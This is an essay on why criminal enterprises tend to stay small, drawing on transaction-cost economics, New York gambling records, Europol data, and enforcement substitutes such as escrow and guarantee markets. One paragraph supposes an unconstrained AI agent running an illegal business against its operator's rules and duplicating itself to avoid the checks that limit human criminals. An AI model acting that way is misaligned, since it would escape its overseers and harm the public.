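# Why criminal enterprises stay small, and whether the same limits would hold for AI agents

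## What does an illegal business have to do without?

An illegal enterprise is a business whose product or method is against the law, so it cannot openly use courts, banks or regulators. Examples include heroin wholesalers, unlicensed bookmakers, loan sharks and groups that lock up a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Many of the economists and criminologists who have studied such businesses describe small groups, often short-lived, each working at one trade in one place, although newspapers and official inquiries have often described secret corporations with a head office, branches and a chain of command. The researchers' usual explanation for the small size is that a lawful company grows with the help of courts, banks, auditors and open hiring, and an illegal one has to manage without them.

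How much difference this makes depends on why lawful companies have the size they do.

### Why firms exist and what sets their size

Among other things, an illegal business has to do without economies of scale, the savings that make each unit cheaper as a business grows. The economist Peter Reuter uses beer as an example in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, a 1985 essay published by the National Institute of Justice, the research branch of the US Department of Justice. A 10,000-gallon vat needs less metal per gallon than a 1,000-gallon one, because volume grows with the cube of the width and surface area only with the square. If the two vats have the same shape and wall thickness, the larger takes only about 4.6 times as much metal. Television advertising also gets cheaper per person, since reaching ten million drinkers costs less than ten times as much as reaching one million.

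If savings of this kind never ran out, one brewer could supply the whole market more cheaply than any set of rivals. They often run out because large-scale production is cheap only if workers act in the firm's interest, and the cost of supervising them can rise quickly as their number grows. Reuter thinks this cost matters more than technology in most illegal trades, because so much of the money goes to people. The price of heroin, for example, may rise a hundredfold between production and final sale, and most of what the customer pays goes to those who move and sell the drug.

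In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase tried to explain why firms exist. Economists held that prices coordinate production, yet a worker who moves from one department of a factory to another does so because somebody orders it. Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going price, negotiate a separate contract for each exchange and, in any longer arrangement, foresee what the seller will need to do. An employment contract replaces these separate bargains with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits and the employer settles the details later. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure the terms are kept.

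One giant firm does not produce everything because organising work inside a firm also costs money. As a manager takes on more transactions, each extra one becomes harder to organise and mistakes become more common, especially when the transactions are spread over many places or differ in kind. In Coase's account, a firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. An invention can make firms larger or smaller by changing these costs. The telephone helps a manager run distant branches, which favours large firms, but it also helps strangers do business with each other. If it lowers the cost of dealing with strangers more than the cost of managing, firms shrink.

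Oliver Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes which transactions belong on the market and which belong inside a firm. Standard goods are best bought on the market. Problems arise when one party invests in something that has little value outside the relationship, such as a machine built to one customer's design. Many bidders compete at first, but after the investment the two parties cannot easily leave each other. No contract foresees everything, and when an expensive surprise comes, each side can exploit the other's dependence. Putting both stages of production under one owner removes this problem, because a common boss can settle the dispute.

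Firms that deal with each other rarely sue, but the possibility of a lawsuit limits what either can threaten. A firm has the final say in disputes within it.

Williamson also explains why a large firm cannot contain many small ones and leave each alone except where intervention would help. The owner would have to promise to let each unit keep its earnings, to interfere only when there was a net gain, and to share that gain honestly. The unit's managers would have to promise to take good care of equipment they no longer owned. None of these promises is self-enforcing, because the owner controls the accounts and neglect of equipment shows only later. Even in a legal firm, then, a merger improves coordination but weakens incentives.

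### What changes when the law bans the product

Reuter had worked on a field study of illegal gambling and loan-sharking in New York, which found many small businesses where official accounts had a single syndicate in control, and wrote the essay to ask whether the finding would hold elsewhere. The argument begins with three consequences of illegality:

1. No court will enforce the enterprise's contracts.
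2. The authorities can seize its assets at any time, once they have found them.
3. Everyone who takes part risks arrest and imprisonment.

These disadvantages matter more in some trades than in others. Heroin dealers face long prison sentences, while people who sell tickets in the "numbers", an illegal lottery, face light ones. Seizure does the most harm in industries that tie up a lot of capital in buildings and equipment. Formal contracts matter a great deal to car dealers but very little to wholesale diamond merchants, who are famous for making deals worth hundreds of thousands of dollars by word of mouth.

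The threat of seizure and arrest gives everyone in an illegal business a reason to limit what others know about it. Any colleague, supplier or customer may become an informant to the authorities or rivals. Hiring more staff, moving into bigger premises and becoming better known are usually signs of success for a lawful firm, but they create more witnesses and evidence against an illegal one. The entrepreneur therefore splits the work among small groups in separate places and loses the cost savings of a large plant. External capital, meaning money from lenders or investors, is also scarce because the business has no audited books to show them.

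Distance also makes an illegal business harder to manage. The head of a lawful company can judge a distant branch by its return on capital, but the head of an illegal one also needs to know whether the people there are careless enough to attract the police. As the National Institute of Justice essay points out, no account book records that. Couriers and telephone calls between cities give the police more opportunities, and expanding to a second city exposes the business to another police force. Adding a second product can have the same effect, because it may bring in another enforcement unit. These risks lead to the prediction that illegal enterprises will tend to be local and stick to one line of business.

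One part of this argument implies that illegal firms should be larger. Without courts to enforce contracts, dealing with outside suppliers is riskier, and Williamson's reasoning suggests bringing the work inside, where a boss can settle disputes. The National Institute of Justice essay accepts much of this reasoning. New suppliers are hard to find, their prices are hard to compare, and one who is arrested may inform on a few customers to get free. Putting the supplier on the payroll reduces all of these problems.

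But an employee sees more of the business than an outsider does and, if arrested, can inform on only one enterprise. Covert work is also hard to supervise, and training makes little sense when the employer or the employee may be in prison next year. In Coase's terms, illegality raises both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising inside the firm, so it makes firms smaller only if the second cost rises by more. Which cost rises more is unclear from theory, so Reuter relies on observation. Heroin importers, wholesalers and retailers dealt with each other at arm's length, marijuana importers bought their flights from independent operators, and bookmakers sold through agents on commission.

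### A claim about "smaller", with no ceiling

Reuter concludes that illegality makes enterprises smaller than they would otherwise be. He does not set a maximum size or show that only small enterprises can survive. A drug business with hundreds of employees would be consistent with his conclusion if a legal firm selling the same drug would have thousands. A market full of tiny illegal firms would not prove the conclusion either, because some legal trades, such as metal stamping, also consist of small specialised firms. Reuter does not estimate how much each cause contributes. He treats violence separately and argues that it does not generally overturn the result.

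The proper test is to compare the same product when it is legal and when it is illegal, and Reuter proposes two thought experiments that do this. In 1985 a few very large American breweries sold beer nationwide, whereas fifty years earlier, just after the repeal of Prohibition, each city had its own local brewers. Brewing and transport had improved in the meantime, but the national brewers also depended on national advertising, the telephone, and banks that could move money between branches immediately. It is hard to imagine production continuing in huge, conspicuous plants, supported by television campaigns, if beer were banned again. The second thought experiment is to legalise marijuana, which in 1985 was handled by small firms, each at one stage of the trade. Firms resembling the tobacco companies might well take over.

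The marijuana half of the experiment has since partly taken place. Before any country allowed commercial production for general use, Jonathan Caulkins (2010) wrote in *Estimated Cost of Production for Legalized Cannabis* that legal wholesale prices might fall to a tenth of their level at the time, but he told readers to treat the figure with considerable skepticism. In later slides, Caulkins (2013) estimated that with no risk of enforcement, producing a pound would cost about $260 in a house converted for growing, $125 in a greenhouse and $30 on an outdoor farm, compared with a wholesale price of $3,000 at the time.

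Most of the difference between the $3,000 price of a pound and the $260 cost of growing it in a house covers risk, handling and profit, and has nothing to do with the size of the operation. Growing in the open, on farmland, cuts the cost to $30, but a hidden business cannot do that. While the ban lasts, growers also have little reason to try. Moving from a house to a field would save $230 on a pound that sells for $3,000, less than 8 per cent, and would put the crop in plain view. The real saving is probably smaller, because field-grown and indoor cannabis are not quite the same product. Once the ban ends and prices fall towards costs, the nearly ninefold difference in growing costs determines who stays in business.

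*Navigating cannabis legalization 2.0* (2018), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, describes this second stage. Low prices threaten all but the most efficient producers with bankruptcy, industrial farms drive out craft growers, and sellers with large marketing budgets drive out family shops. Reuter expected this direction. But cannabis is only one product, and an easy one to farm. The size of the effect could be quite different in gambling or lending, which have no crop to bring into the open.

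### Why a mafia is not a large illegal firm

The Mafia seems to contradict the claim that criminal businesses are small. In *The paradoxes of organized crime*, Letizia Paoli (2002) traces the difficulty to the phrase "organised crime", which people use for both the supply of illegal goods and services and large criminal organisations, as if they were the same. In 1951 a US Senate committee under Estes Kefauver reported that a nationwide syndicate called the Mafia usually controlled the most lucrative rackets. The sociologist Donald Cressey later described its American branch as something close to a rational bureaucracy. Critics objected to the ethnic stereotype and proposed studying "illegal enterprise" instead, but some of their successors assumed that illegal markets must produce big corporations, as legal markets do.

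Paoli argues that illegal markets have no built-in tendency towards large firms, because suppliers work both without the state, which will not enforce their agreements, and against it, since it may arrest them. Large and lasting criminal organisations do exist, among them the Sicilian Cosa Nostra, the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza, but illegal markets did not produce them. The two Italian groups go back to the middle of the nineteenth century, and the forerunners of the others to the eighteenth, before modern illegal markets took shape. They are brotherhoods, held together by initiation rites and lifelong obligations. The 'Ndrangheta consists of about ninety families, each of which plans its own ventures, and individual members commonly trade on their own account, with outsiders if they like. The number of members in a brotherhood is therefore a poor guide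 to the size of any business they run.

Researchers disagree about what these organisations mainly do. Kumar and Skaperdas (2008) argue in *On the Economics of Organized Crime* that their core function is selling protection, which may be against the seller's own threats. They argue that such a group can live on protection alone, whereas a drug trade cannot run without someone to enforce its bargains, and they liken mafiosi to feudal lords. Paoli thinks it is too narrow to focus only on protection, because mafias have also gathered votes, supported members' families and at times fought for political causes. On either view, these organisations resemble a primitive government more than a company. They can be called protection groups, meaning criminal organisations whose main business is selling or imposing protection and settling disputes, not trading goods.

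Some criminal groups that live by trade do grow large. *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) describes drug-trafficking syndicates in Colombia and Mexico that have become large and rich while only occasionally settling disputes for other criminals, though they have proved fragile under aggressive law enforcement. Their size doesn't contradict Reuter's theory, which sets no upper limit on how large an illegal business can become.

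The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, for instance by writing and running programs, sending messages or making payments. An unconstrained AI agent pursues its ends without regard to the law or its operator's rules. If such an agent went into business, no court would enforce its contracts, and the authorities could seize its money and the computers it ran on. The threat of prison would not deter it, although the threat of being shut down might. Yet much of the explanation for why illegal firms stay small depends on their human staff, who shirk when nobody is watching and may talk when the police offer them a deal. An agent could use copies of itself instead, and it is not clear that a copy would do either. Coase's remark about the telephone also applies here. Copies might lower the cost of running a large secret organisation,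 but the same software might also make it easier for small operators to find and check one another, and the effect on size would depend on which cost fell further.

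## How small are criminal enterprises in fact?

Illegal businesses publish no accounts, so nearly everything researchers know about their size comes from the police. The evidence is sometimes the business's own books, seized in a raid, and sometimes only an officer's estimate of how many people belong to a group.

### Bookmakers and numbers banks in New York

Reuter's theory came out of fieldwork in New York, which he and Jonathan Rubinstein reported in *Illegal Gambling in New York* (National Institute of Justice, 1982). If the Mafia had a monopoly, as officials believed, profits should have been concentrated in the part of the trade it controlled, and newcomers should have found it hard to enter. Other police departments routinely destroyed seized records when a case ended, but New York's had kept a large volume of them. Reuter and Rubinstein obtained records from raids between 1965 and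 1977, read prosecutors' files in Brooklyn and Nassau County, and interviewed detectives and informants. Wiretaps were less useful, because the researchers usually had no legal access to them and tapes without transcripts took too long to use.

In the numbers game, customers bet on a number of up to three digits, and a correct three-digit guess paid 500 or 600 to 1. Collectors took bets in shops or on street routes, each controller gathered the slips from several collectors, and a "bank" kept the books and bore the losses. The average bank in the National Institute of Justice study took about $2 million a year in bets and made a gross profit of about $100,000. After an estimated $30,000 for two clerks and an office manager and $17,500 for rent, legal fees, supplies and borrowing, the owner kept about $52,500. A bank that took $5 million a year, roughly the sales of a big city supermarket,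 counted as large, and the largest took $17 million. Banks that belonged to Mafia members or their close associates were somewhat larger than the others and, as a group, lost money.

By then, bookmakers took mostly sports bets over the telephone and could handle more money with about as few people. Most were partnerships, and they rarely employed as many as five clerks. The "Big Store", reputedly the city's largest for many years, apparently ran with the bookmaker and one clerk in the room. Some bookmakers handled $1 million a week, although a well-run operation could expect to keep only 0.5 to 1 per cent of that in the long run. In 1967 the police listed 58 separate operations, none of which took more than a tenth of the estimated betting.

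The way bookmakers paid their runners made it hard to hold a large business together. A runner brought in customers and received half of what they lost, but put up no money. If the customers won $2,000 in the first week, the bookmaker paid them and recorded a $2,000 debt, called a red figure, against the runner. The runner then earned nothing until the customers had lost $2,000. A runner who took the customers to another bookmaker could start collecting half of their losses at once. Bookmakers were therefore most likely to lose a runner just after they had paid out heavily to that runner's customers. Bookmakers who got into money or legal trouble often became runners for somebody else, at least for a time.

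A group of 12 to 15 major bookmakers tried to raise prices together. At the start of a baseball season they announced odds that gave them a bigger margin, but within three weeks they had lost so much business to bookmakers offering the old terms that they gave up. According to the later National Institute of Justice essay, the group could neither identify all these rivals nor coerce them. Angelo DeCarlo, a major Mafia figure, had several numbers banks in New Jersey. Between 1961 and 1964, an FBI microphone in a room where he did business recorded talk of cutting the payout from 600 to 1 to 500 to 1. That plan also failed, because too few other banks would join. These two episodes are better evidence against a monopoly than any count of firms, since they don't depend on the police having found every firm.

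It is less clear how far the findings extend beyond these two trades, or beyond New York. The evidence on loansharking was thinner, and the National Institute of Justice study concludes only that central control seems unlikely. New York was also unusually hard to monopolise because it had five district attorneys and, by reputation, five Mafia families, while no other American city was thought to have more than one family. Slight evidence suggests that bookmaking was also fragmented in Detroit, where an official in the 1970s cited a study that had found 56 operations taking a total of only $14 million a year, or about $250,000 each.

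Two of the results do little to support the theory. Clerks in a numbers bank could cheat by adding a winning slip after the result came in. Reuter and Rubinstein reasoned that a bigger staff would be harder to watch, so bigger banks should earn less on each dollar bet. In their records, bigger banks earned slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance. They also tried to find out how long banks lasted, but could seldom be sure that two raids some years apart had hit the same bank. The claim that these businesses were short-lived therefore rests more on what people said about their careers than on measured lifespans.

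### Europol's list of 731 networks

*Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (June 2026), a report by the EU's police agency, Europol, covers 731 networks that member states and partner countries named as the most dangerous they know of. Most have no more than 50 members, but total membership is above 400,000. If all 731 networks had 50 members, the total would be only 36,550, so more than nine-tenths of the members must belong to the minority of larger networks. Europol attributes the high total mainly to a few very large networks, with over 100,000 members, that carry out cyber-attacks and online fraud.

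The total membership is misleading on its own. *New Europol report delves into EU's most threatening criminal networks*, Hess's news story for Euronews, gives the 731 networks and the 400,000 members but omits the figure of 50. Dividing members by networks gives an average of about 550, which describes hardly any ordinary network.

Very large networks also explain why Europol has given two totals for 2024. In its first report of this kind, Europol put the membership of 821 networks at more than 25,000, but it now gives almost 80,000. The earlier figure left out every network with 1,000 members or more as an outlier. Those networks must have had about 55,000 members, so there were at most about 55 of them, and the remaining networks averaged a little over 30 members each. Leaving out the largest networks gives a fair idea of the usual network's size but omits about two-thirds of the members.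 The 2024 list contained almost no cybercrime, so the rise from 80,000 to 400,000 does not show that organised crime grew fivefold in two years.

The list also supports the prediction that illegal businesses stick to one trade, since 77 per cent of the networks have a single main criminal activity. But the categories are so broad that a cartel that ships cocaine from South America and controls every step up to its distribution in Europe counts as a specialist in drug trafficking. The heroin and marijuana dealers in Reuter's essay each handled only one stage. More than a third of the networks work with no other network, and some of these run the whole process themselves. By contrast, 19 only launder money for other criminals.

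Drug trafficking also shows how much size can vary within one trade. The Latin American cartels on the list have between 1,000 and 20,000 members and a strict hierarchy. According to Europol, they sell to European buyers one transaction at a time and do not extend their command structure across the Atlantic. This trade looks more like Reuter's account of separate firms trading with one another than the cartels' size would suggest.

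Reuter's prediction that illegal businesses would be local fits these networks less well. About a quarter of them are active in more than seven countries, and more than half operate both inside and outside the EU. But this is a list of threats to the whole EU, so it favours groups that cross borders over gangs that stay in one town.

Legal companies are involved in 85 per cent of the networks. Most often the criminals set up the company themselves or get control of it through its managers. Drug traffickers, who use such companies most, gain transport, storage and a plausible reason for moving goods. An illegal business can therefore use lawful institutions as long as it lies about what it does. A haulage firm that hides cocaine among fruit can presumably open a bank account and sue a customer who pays late for the fruit, but it still cannot go to court over a drug deal.

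### How long the networks last

Of the 821 networks on the 2024 list, 623, or 76 per cent, were no longer on it two years later. Not all of them necessarily disbanded. Europol counted a network as gone if the country concerned sent no update, and some countries may have dropped networks because they had adopted stricter criteria. Police may also stop watching a group after its leaders go to prison, while the remaining members carry on quietly or move elsewhere. It is also hard to tell whether a ransomware gang has disbanded, since the same people often return under a new name.

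However, nearly 80 per cent of the current networks have been active for at least three years, and 34 per cent for ten years or more. These figures probably exaggerate how long criminal groups usually last, because a group that exists for ten years has far more chances to come to the attention of the police and get onto a list than one that breaks up after six months. The 533 networks new to the list are not necessarily young, because some had been under investigation for years before a country chose to include them.

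The 198 networks that stayed on the list are larger than those that left it, work in more countries and more often have a mafia-style hierarchy. They have typically been active for decades. They also bribe people and set up legal companies more often. Almost half of them combine several kinds of crime, compared with fewer than one in ten of those that left.

If staying small and specialised were the best protection against the police, one might expect the longest-lasting networks to be small and specialised. But a network that lasts for decades has time to grow, so its size may be a result of its survival. Bribery may also have protected some of the large ones. The comparison is partly circular too, because the list contains only networks that the police consider threatening, and size and reach help make a network threatening. A small gang could have dropped off the list without changing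 at all. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that police pressure simply removes large organisations and leaves small ones behind.

### Who counts as a member?

A numbers bank with two clerks and a manager was tiny, but it depended on many people outside the office. The Brooklyn Rail (2005), a local magazine, reports that a 1972 study by New York's public betting corporation conservatively estimated that 15,000 people worked in the numbers trade, while advocates of the game put the figure at over 100,000. Most of them must have worked outside the banks' offices, taking bets and carrying slips. If they counted as employees, some banks had a large workforce.

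The National Institute of Justice study gives reasons to doubt that collectors were employees of the banks. Many did not know which bank their controller worked for. Some seem to have set their own payout rates. Many kept bets of less than ten cents for themselves, and the banks made no systematic effort to prevent this. These collectors resembled independent shopkeepers who bought from a wholesaler. Classifying them as independent makes the firms small and the market large, and this choice affects the estimate of firm size more than any counting error would.

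Europol has the same problem and admits that the line between belonging to a network, cooperating with it and selling it a service is becoming harder to draw. It uses "members" in its text but "suspects" in its table of average sizes. It treats the Com as one network, though the Com is a collection of many online groups, made up largely of children and teenagers, that promote violence and abuse. It also lists the group behind Kidflix, a site for videos of child abuse that had more than 1.8 million registered users. Those users cannot all be in a total of just over 400,000, so somebody must have decided which of them, if any, counted as members. Other cases are easier to classify. An investment fraud in Albania had around 450 people working in call centres, with teams, team leaders and senior managers, and would be a medium-sized company on almost any definition.

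Police also see only part of what exists. Reuter and Rubinstein compared 197 defendants in federal gambling cases with the New York police's file of known gamblers and found only 29 names in both. Some of the difference arose because federal agents arrested minor figures whom local officers would have ignored, but the local file also included many minor figures. With so little overlap, each agency could easily have missed whole businesses or mistaken one branch of a larger business for the whole.

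People also mistake many small enterprises for one large one. In the late 1940s, several hundred bookmakers paid off the police through Harry Gross, a small-time Brooklyn bookmaker. When investigators exposed the arrangement, people believed it was a vast gambling ring. According to the National Institute of Justice study, very few of these bookmakers took more than local bets at a corner bar, and they had joined together only because the police demanded money. Gross did not control them, and they went on taking bets as usual after the scandal.

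## How do criminals make agreements hold without courts?

A criminal business that stays small and keeps to one trade often has to deal with other businesses. A heroin importer needs wholesalers, and a fraudster needs somebody to launder the takings. In most deals one side pays or delivers first, and the other can then keep everything because the victim cannot sue. Criminals have several substitutes for contract law, but most work only among a few people or for limited sums, so they also affect how large a criminal business can become.

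### The prospect of another deal

The simplest reason to keep a bargain is that it may lead to more of them. Suppose a supplier earns 10 from each honest deal with a wholesaler, but could take the wholesaler's money once, deliver nothing and gain 40. The wholesaler would then never come back. If p is the chance, after each deal, that there will be another, the supplier can expect honest dealing to bring in

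10 + 10p + 10p² + … = 10 / (1 − p).

This comes to 40 when p is 75 per cent, so honesty pays only if p is at least that high. At 90 per cent, honest dealing is worth 100. At 70 per cent it is worth about 33, so a supplier who cares only about money will cheat.

Police pressure lowers this chance. Suppose the supplier and the wholesaler each run a separate 10 per cent risk of arrest between deals. Both will still be free 81 per cent of the time, and honest dealing is worth about 53. If each risk rises to 15 per cent, that falls to 72 per cent, honest dealing is worth about 36, and cheating earns more. A crackdown can therefore cause fraud between dealers whom the police never arrest. Arrests are more likely to end a venture that depends on more people. If four people all have to stay free and nobody can replace them, a 10 per cent risk each leaves only a 66 per cent chance of carrying on.

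The wholesaler could make cheating less attractive by paying only half in advance. The supplier could then steal only 20, and honesty would be more profitable at any chance above 50 per cent. But this lets the wholesaler take the goods and never pay the other half. The calculation also assumes that a lost partner is hard to replace. In a big city, a cheat may find another wholesaler who hasn't heard about the cheating.

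### Reputation and family

If word gets around, a supplier who robs one wholesaler loses the others too, as a dishonest diamond merchant would. Criminals have more trouble spreading the word, because a name that every wholesaler knows will probably reach the police too. The National Institute of Justice essay mentions that even in bookmaking, where the penalties were modest, colleagues of many years sometimes did not know each other's names. It is hard to warn people about a cheat whose name you do not know. A warning may also be a rival's lie, and criminals have no court to decide whether it is true.

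Family ties avoid some of these problems. Relatives know each other and usually expect to keep dealing with each other. Skaperdas (2001) notes in *The political economy of organized crime* that blood relationships and intermarriage are important for membership of the 'Ndrangheta. An employer can also treat unrelated people as family, but Reuter points out that this is believable and affordable only with a few of them. A family also has a limited number of adults, and they may not include the best person for a skilled job such as forgery.

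### Giving a partner something to hold

Criminals can also make a promise believable by giving a partner evidence against themselves. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, argue that this makes rule-breakers trustworthy because their partners can denounce them. Suppose two smugglers photograph each other with the contraband, so that if one cheats, the other can send the picture to the police. If cheating brings in 40 but being reported is as bad as losing 35, the cheat is left with 5. A single honest deal brings in 10, so the bargain would hold even if the two never expected to meet again.

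Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that the authorities unknowingly pay to enforce such bargains. The more reliably the police punish smuggling, the better the photograph works as a guarantee. Police pressure can therefore reduce trust by shortening relationships, which encourages cheating, but also increase it by making threats to report a partner more powerful.

The threat is believable only if the injured partner would carry it out. A smuggler who sends in the photograph may be exposed by the other smuggler, or may have to explain who took it. Partners who keep their word are also at risk, because an arrested smuggler can hand over the photograph in return for leniency, a reduced penalty for informing on the others. Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, describe further risks using a model of political leaders who hold damaging material on their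 subordinates. The material may leak by accident, and even if nothing leaks, it can harm an organisation if people know it works this way. The leak is probably the bigger worry for a smuggler, who has less of a public reputation to lose than a politician.

### Why violence rarely produces a monopoly

Criminals can punish a cheat with violence, which is less risky to use in an illegal market because victims who go to the police have to explain what the quarrel was about. The National Institute of Justice essay argues that taking over a market by violence will seldom be profitable, although many writers have assumed that the most violent gang can do it.

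Reuter assumes that city gangs have similar weapons and skills, so the larger gang wins, and that a leader can recruit more men quickly. Informants regularly described a criminal sending some "kid" in a local store, whom he barely knew, on a violent errand. Suppose control of a market is worth $1 million a year and each gunman costs $20,000. A leader with 30 gunmen keeps $400,000. But a rival can hire 31, drive the leader out and keep $380,000, and somebody else can then hire 32. Only a leader with 50 gunmen is safe, and their wages use up the whole $1 million.

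Even so, some gangs have made money from monopolies based on violence, and Reuter thinks they could because they came first. Recruits to a new gang want higher pay than members of the old one because they expect the old gang to attack them. The new gang also cannot tell how many gunmen the old one still has, so it has to hire more than it probably needs. Once a gang is established, its leader can let the force shrink and rely on its reputation. The Mafia families that dominated crime in some American cities in 1985 had emerged from the gang wars of Prohibition, and their armies seemed to have disappeared since. Reuter says this fits the argument but is hardly a rigorous test of it.

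A feared name also attracts the police. Federal strike forces against organised crime seem to have judged their success by the number and rank of the Mafia members they convicted. When Black and Hispanic gangs took over gambling, loansharking and drugs in their own communities, the Mafia apparently did not try to stop them by force. It may have expected to lose too much in a gang war, since the police reacted more severely to its violence than to violence by the newer gangs.

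Some trades are also hard to threaten. A telephone bookmaker or a marijuana dealer has no fixed address, whereas a gang can find a numbers collector because customers have to be able to find him. Chicago's gangs had conspicuous targets in bars and beer trucks during Prohibition, but they still took several years to divide the city into territories. The argument is weaker where one gang has much better weapons than the rest. Reuter also makes an exception for places where a corrupt police force has sole authority and can arrest a gang's competitors.

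### Hiring someone to settle disputes

New York's private garbage collectors, called carters, worked in a legal trade but had an illegal agreement not to compete for each other's customers. No court would have enforced it. In *Regulating Rackets*, Reuter (1984) counts about 300 firms, the largest with fewer than 20 trucks. The agreement lasted for decades despite the number of firms, whereas the New York bookmakers' agreement quickly collapsed. Reuter roughly estimates that the carters' agreement accounted for $36 million of the $120 million that customers paid in 1980.

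When two carters claimed the same customer, they went to their trade association's grievance committee. Each brought ledger pages, and whoever had served the address first usually won. If the customer could not be moved back, the loser had to hand over another customer of about the same value or pay a fixed multiple of the monthly bill. After two carters were found to have forged ledger pages and scuffed them to look old, the committee also wanted outside evidence, such as a bill.

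A Mafia member sat on the committee in Brooklyn, and an informant described a similar arrangement in another borough. One participant had not heard of any carter defying a ruling in two decades. Reuter thinks the implied threat of force is the most plausible explanation for this compliance. But most of the owners were sons or grandsons of the founders, almost all were Italian, and they lent each other trucks when one broke down, so some might have cooperated without that threat.

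The Mafia's bad reputation in this trade seems to have held up despite police attention. Reuter found fourteen criminal investigations since 1956, and suspects that each one made honest firms more afraid to enter the business. The carters still had to trust the man on the committee. He had no stake in most disputes, but when he did, he probably favored his own client, and the other members would go along.

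Skaperdas points out a general problem with buying protection, which is that the seller can use its weapons against the customer. A mafia that collects regular payments has a reason not to, because it would lose future payments, just as a supplier who cheats a steady wholesaler would lose future sales. In both cases, the reason disappears if they expect to be out of business soon.

### Ratings and escrow on the darknet

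In escrow, a third party holds the payment until both sides have delivered. If it works, there is little left to steal, and two strangers can trade safely even if they never deal with each other again. Darknet markets, which are websites reached through software that hides users' locations, made escrow routine. On Silk Road, which opened in 2011 and sold mostly drugs, the market normally held a buyer's bitcoin until the buyer confirmed that the package had arrived. Buyers then rated the seller, so sellers could build a reputation under a made-up name without revealing their identity.

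Ratings can be faked, and a seller with hundreds of good ones can take a last round of orders and send nothing. Escrow prevents this unless buyers release the money early, as some sellers persuaded them to do. The bigger weakness is that the market's operator holds everyone's money. Suppose a market sells $10 million of goods a month, takes a 4 per cent commission and has $5 million in escrow at any time. The operator can earn $400,000 a month honestly or steal $5 million once. By the formula for repeated dealing, honesty pays only if the market has at least a 92 per cent chance of surviving each month.

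Operators of darknet markets have often taken their users' money. Evolution's operators disappeared in 2015 with bitcoin worth about $12 million. According to US prosecutors, the operators of Wall Street Market took about $11 million in 2019, shortly before German police arrested them. Some ransomware operators have also cheated their affiliates, the independent attackers who use their software for a share of the ransom.

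Bitcoin offers a partial solution by letting a buyer, a seller and a market lock up a payment that any two of them can release, so the market cannot take it alone. But this is harder to use, and it does not protect a buyer if the market and the seller are the same person.

### Huione and the other guarantee markets

A much larger trade has grown up since 2021 on Telegram, a messaging service. In Chinese-language chat groups called guarantee markets, merchants sell stolen personal data, fake investment websites and money laundering to people who run online scams. *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, explains that each merchant leaves a deposit with the market, which can use it to compensate customers who do not get what they paid for. Payments are in USDT, a cryptocurrency that its issuer, Tether,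 keeps at one dollar. The largest market, Huione Guarantee, also offered ordinary escrow, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*.

Huione handled at least $31 billion, compared with $216 million for Silk Road and about $1 billion for AlphaBay, a later darknet market. The comparison is a little unfair because the total for a money-laundering market probably includes the stolen money passing through it, not just the fees merchants earn. Many of the published totals also come from one cryptocurrency-tracing company, Elliptic, whose co-founder, Tom Robinson, wrote the RUSI commentary. Still, Huione would be far larger than Silk Road even if the estimate were ten times too high.

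Huione may have won trust more easily than an anonymous darknet operator did. It belonged to the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with a payments business and close links to the country's ruling family. A group like that has more to lose by stealing the deposits, and merchants could expect it to still be operating the next month.

It was also easier for governments to find. On 1 May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime unit named the Huione Group as a major money-laundering concern, and on 13 May Telegram removed the channels of Huione Guarantee and its rival Xinbi Guarantee, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*. Huione announced that it was closing, but encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, in which it had a 30 per cent stake. By late June, as much money was flowing into Tudou as had flowed into Huione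 before the ban, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

Tudou handled $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) describes the end of trading in Tudou's public Telegram groups, although its gambling operations continued. In April, the chairman of the Huione Group, Cambodia's best-known guarantee business, was extradited to China. Two months later the U.S. Department of Justice seized a cloud computing account that hosted some of the group's systems.

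Xinbi had opened new channels after the ban, and Telegram left them alone. Telegram said it had stopped prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around controls on moving money abroad. Xinbi grew to more than half a million users and handled $35 million a day. Britain imposed sanctions on it in March 2026, and the United States followed on 9 September. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the US government also seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets, including two that Xinbi used to collect payments from vendors. A court had authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and the main one was gone that day. By then Xinbi had handled at least $24 billion.

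It is not clear what has replaced Xinbi. Its operators said they would switch to USDD, another dollar-linked cryptocurrency that is harder to seize. Robinson expected them to try to relaunch but to find it very difficult. There are dozens of similar markets, and vendors move between them. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026) describes a vendor, the Tajin Group, that left the Dabai Guarantee market in April 2026 and opened on Xinbi around May. The markets allow a vendor to use only one at a time, which presumably makes expulsion a more serious threat. IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026) summarises research by the security company Rapid7, which found that buyers elsewhere in the fraud trade have scattered to smaller specialist shops and Telegram channels after police closed large markets.

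### How much of a court's work can escrow do?

Escrow works well for a short exchange that an outsider can check, such as the sale of a list of card numbers. It needs no family tie or threat of violence, and it works regardless of who the trader is, or even whether the trader is a person. Escrow lowers what Coase called the cost of using the market, which makes it easier for small businesses to stay separate. Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors shortly before the US sanctions, and they could find customers and get paid without joining one large firm.

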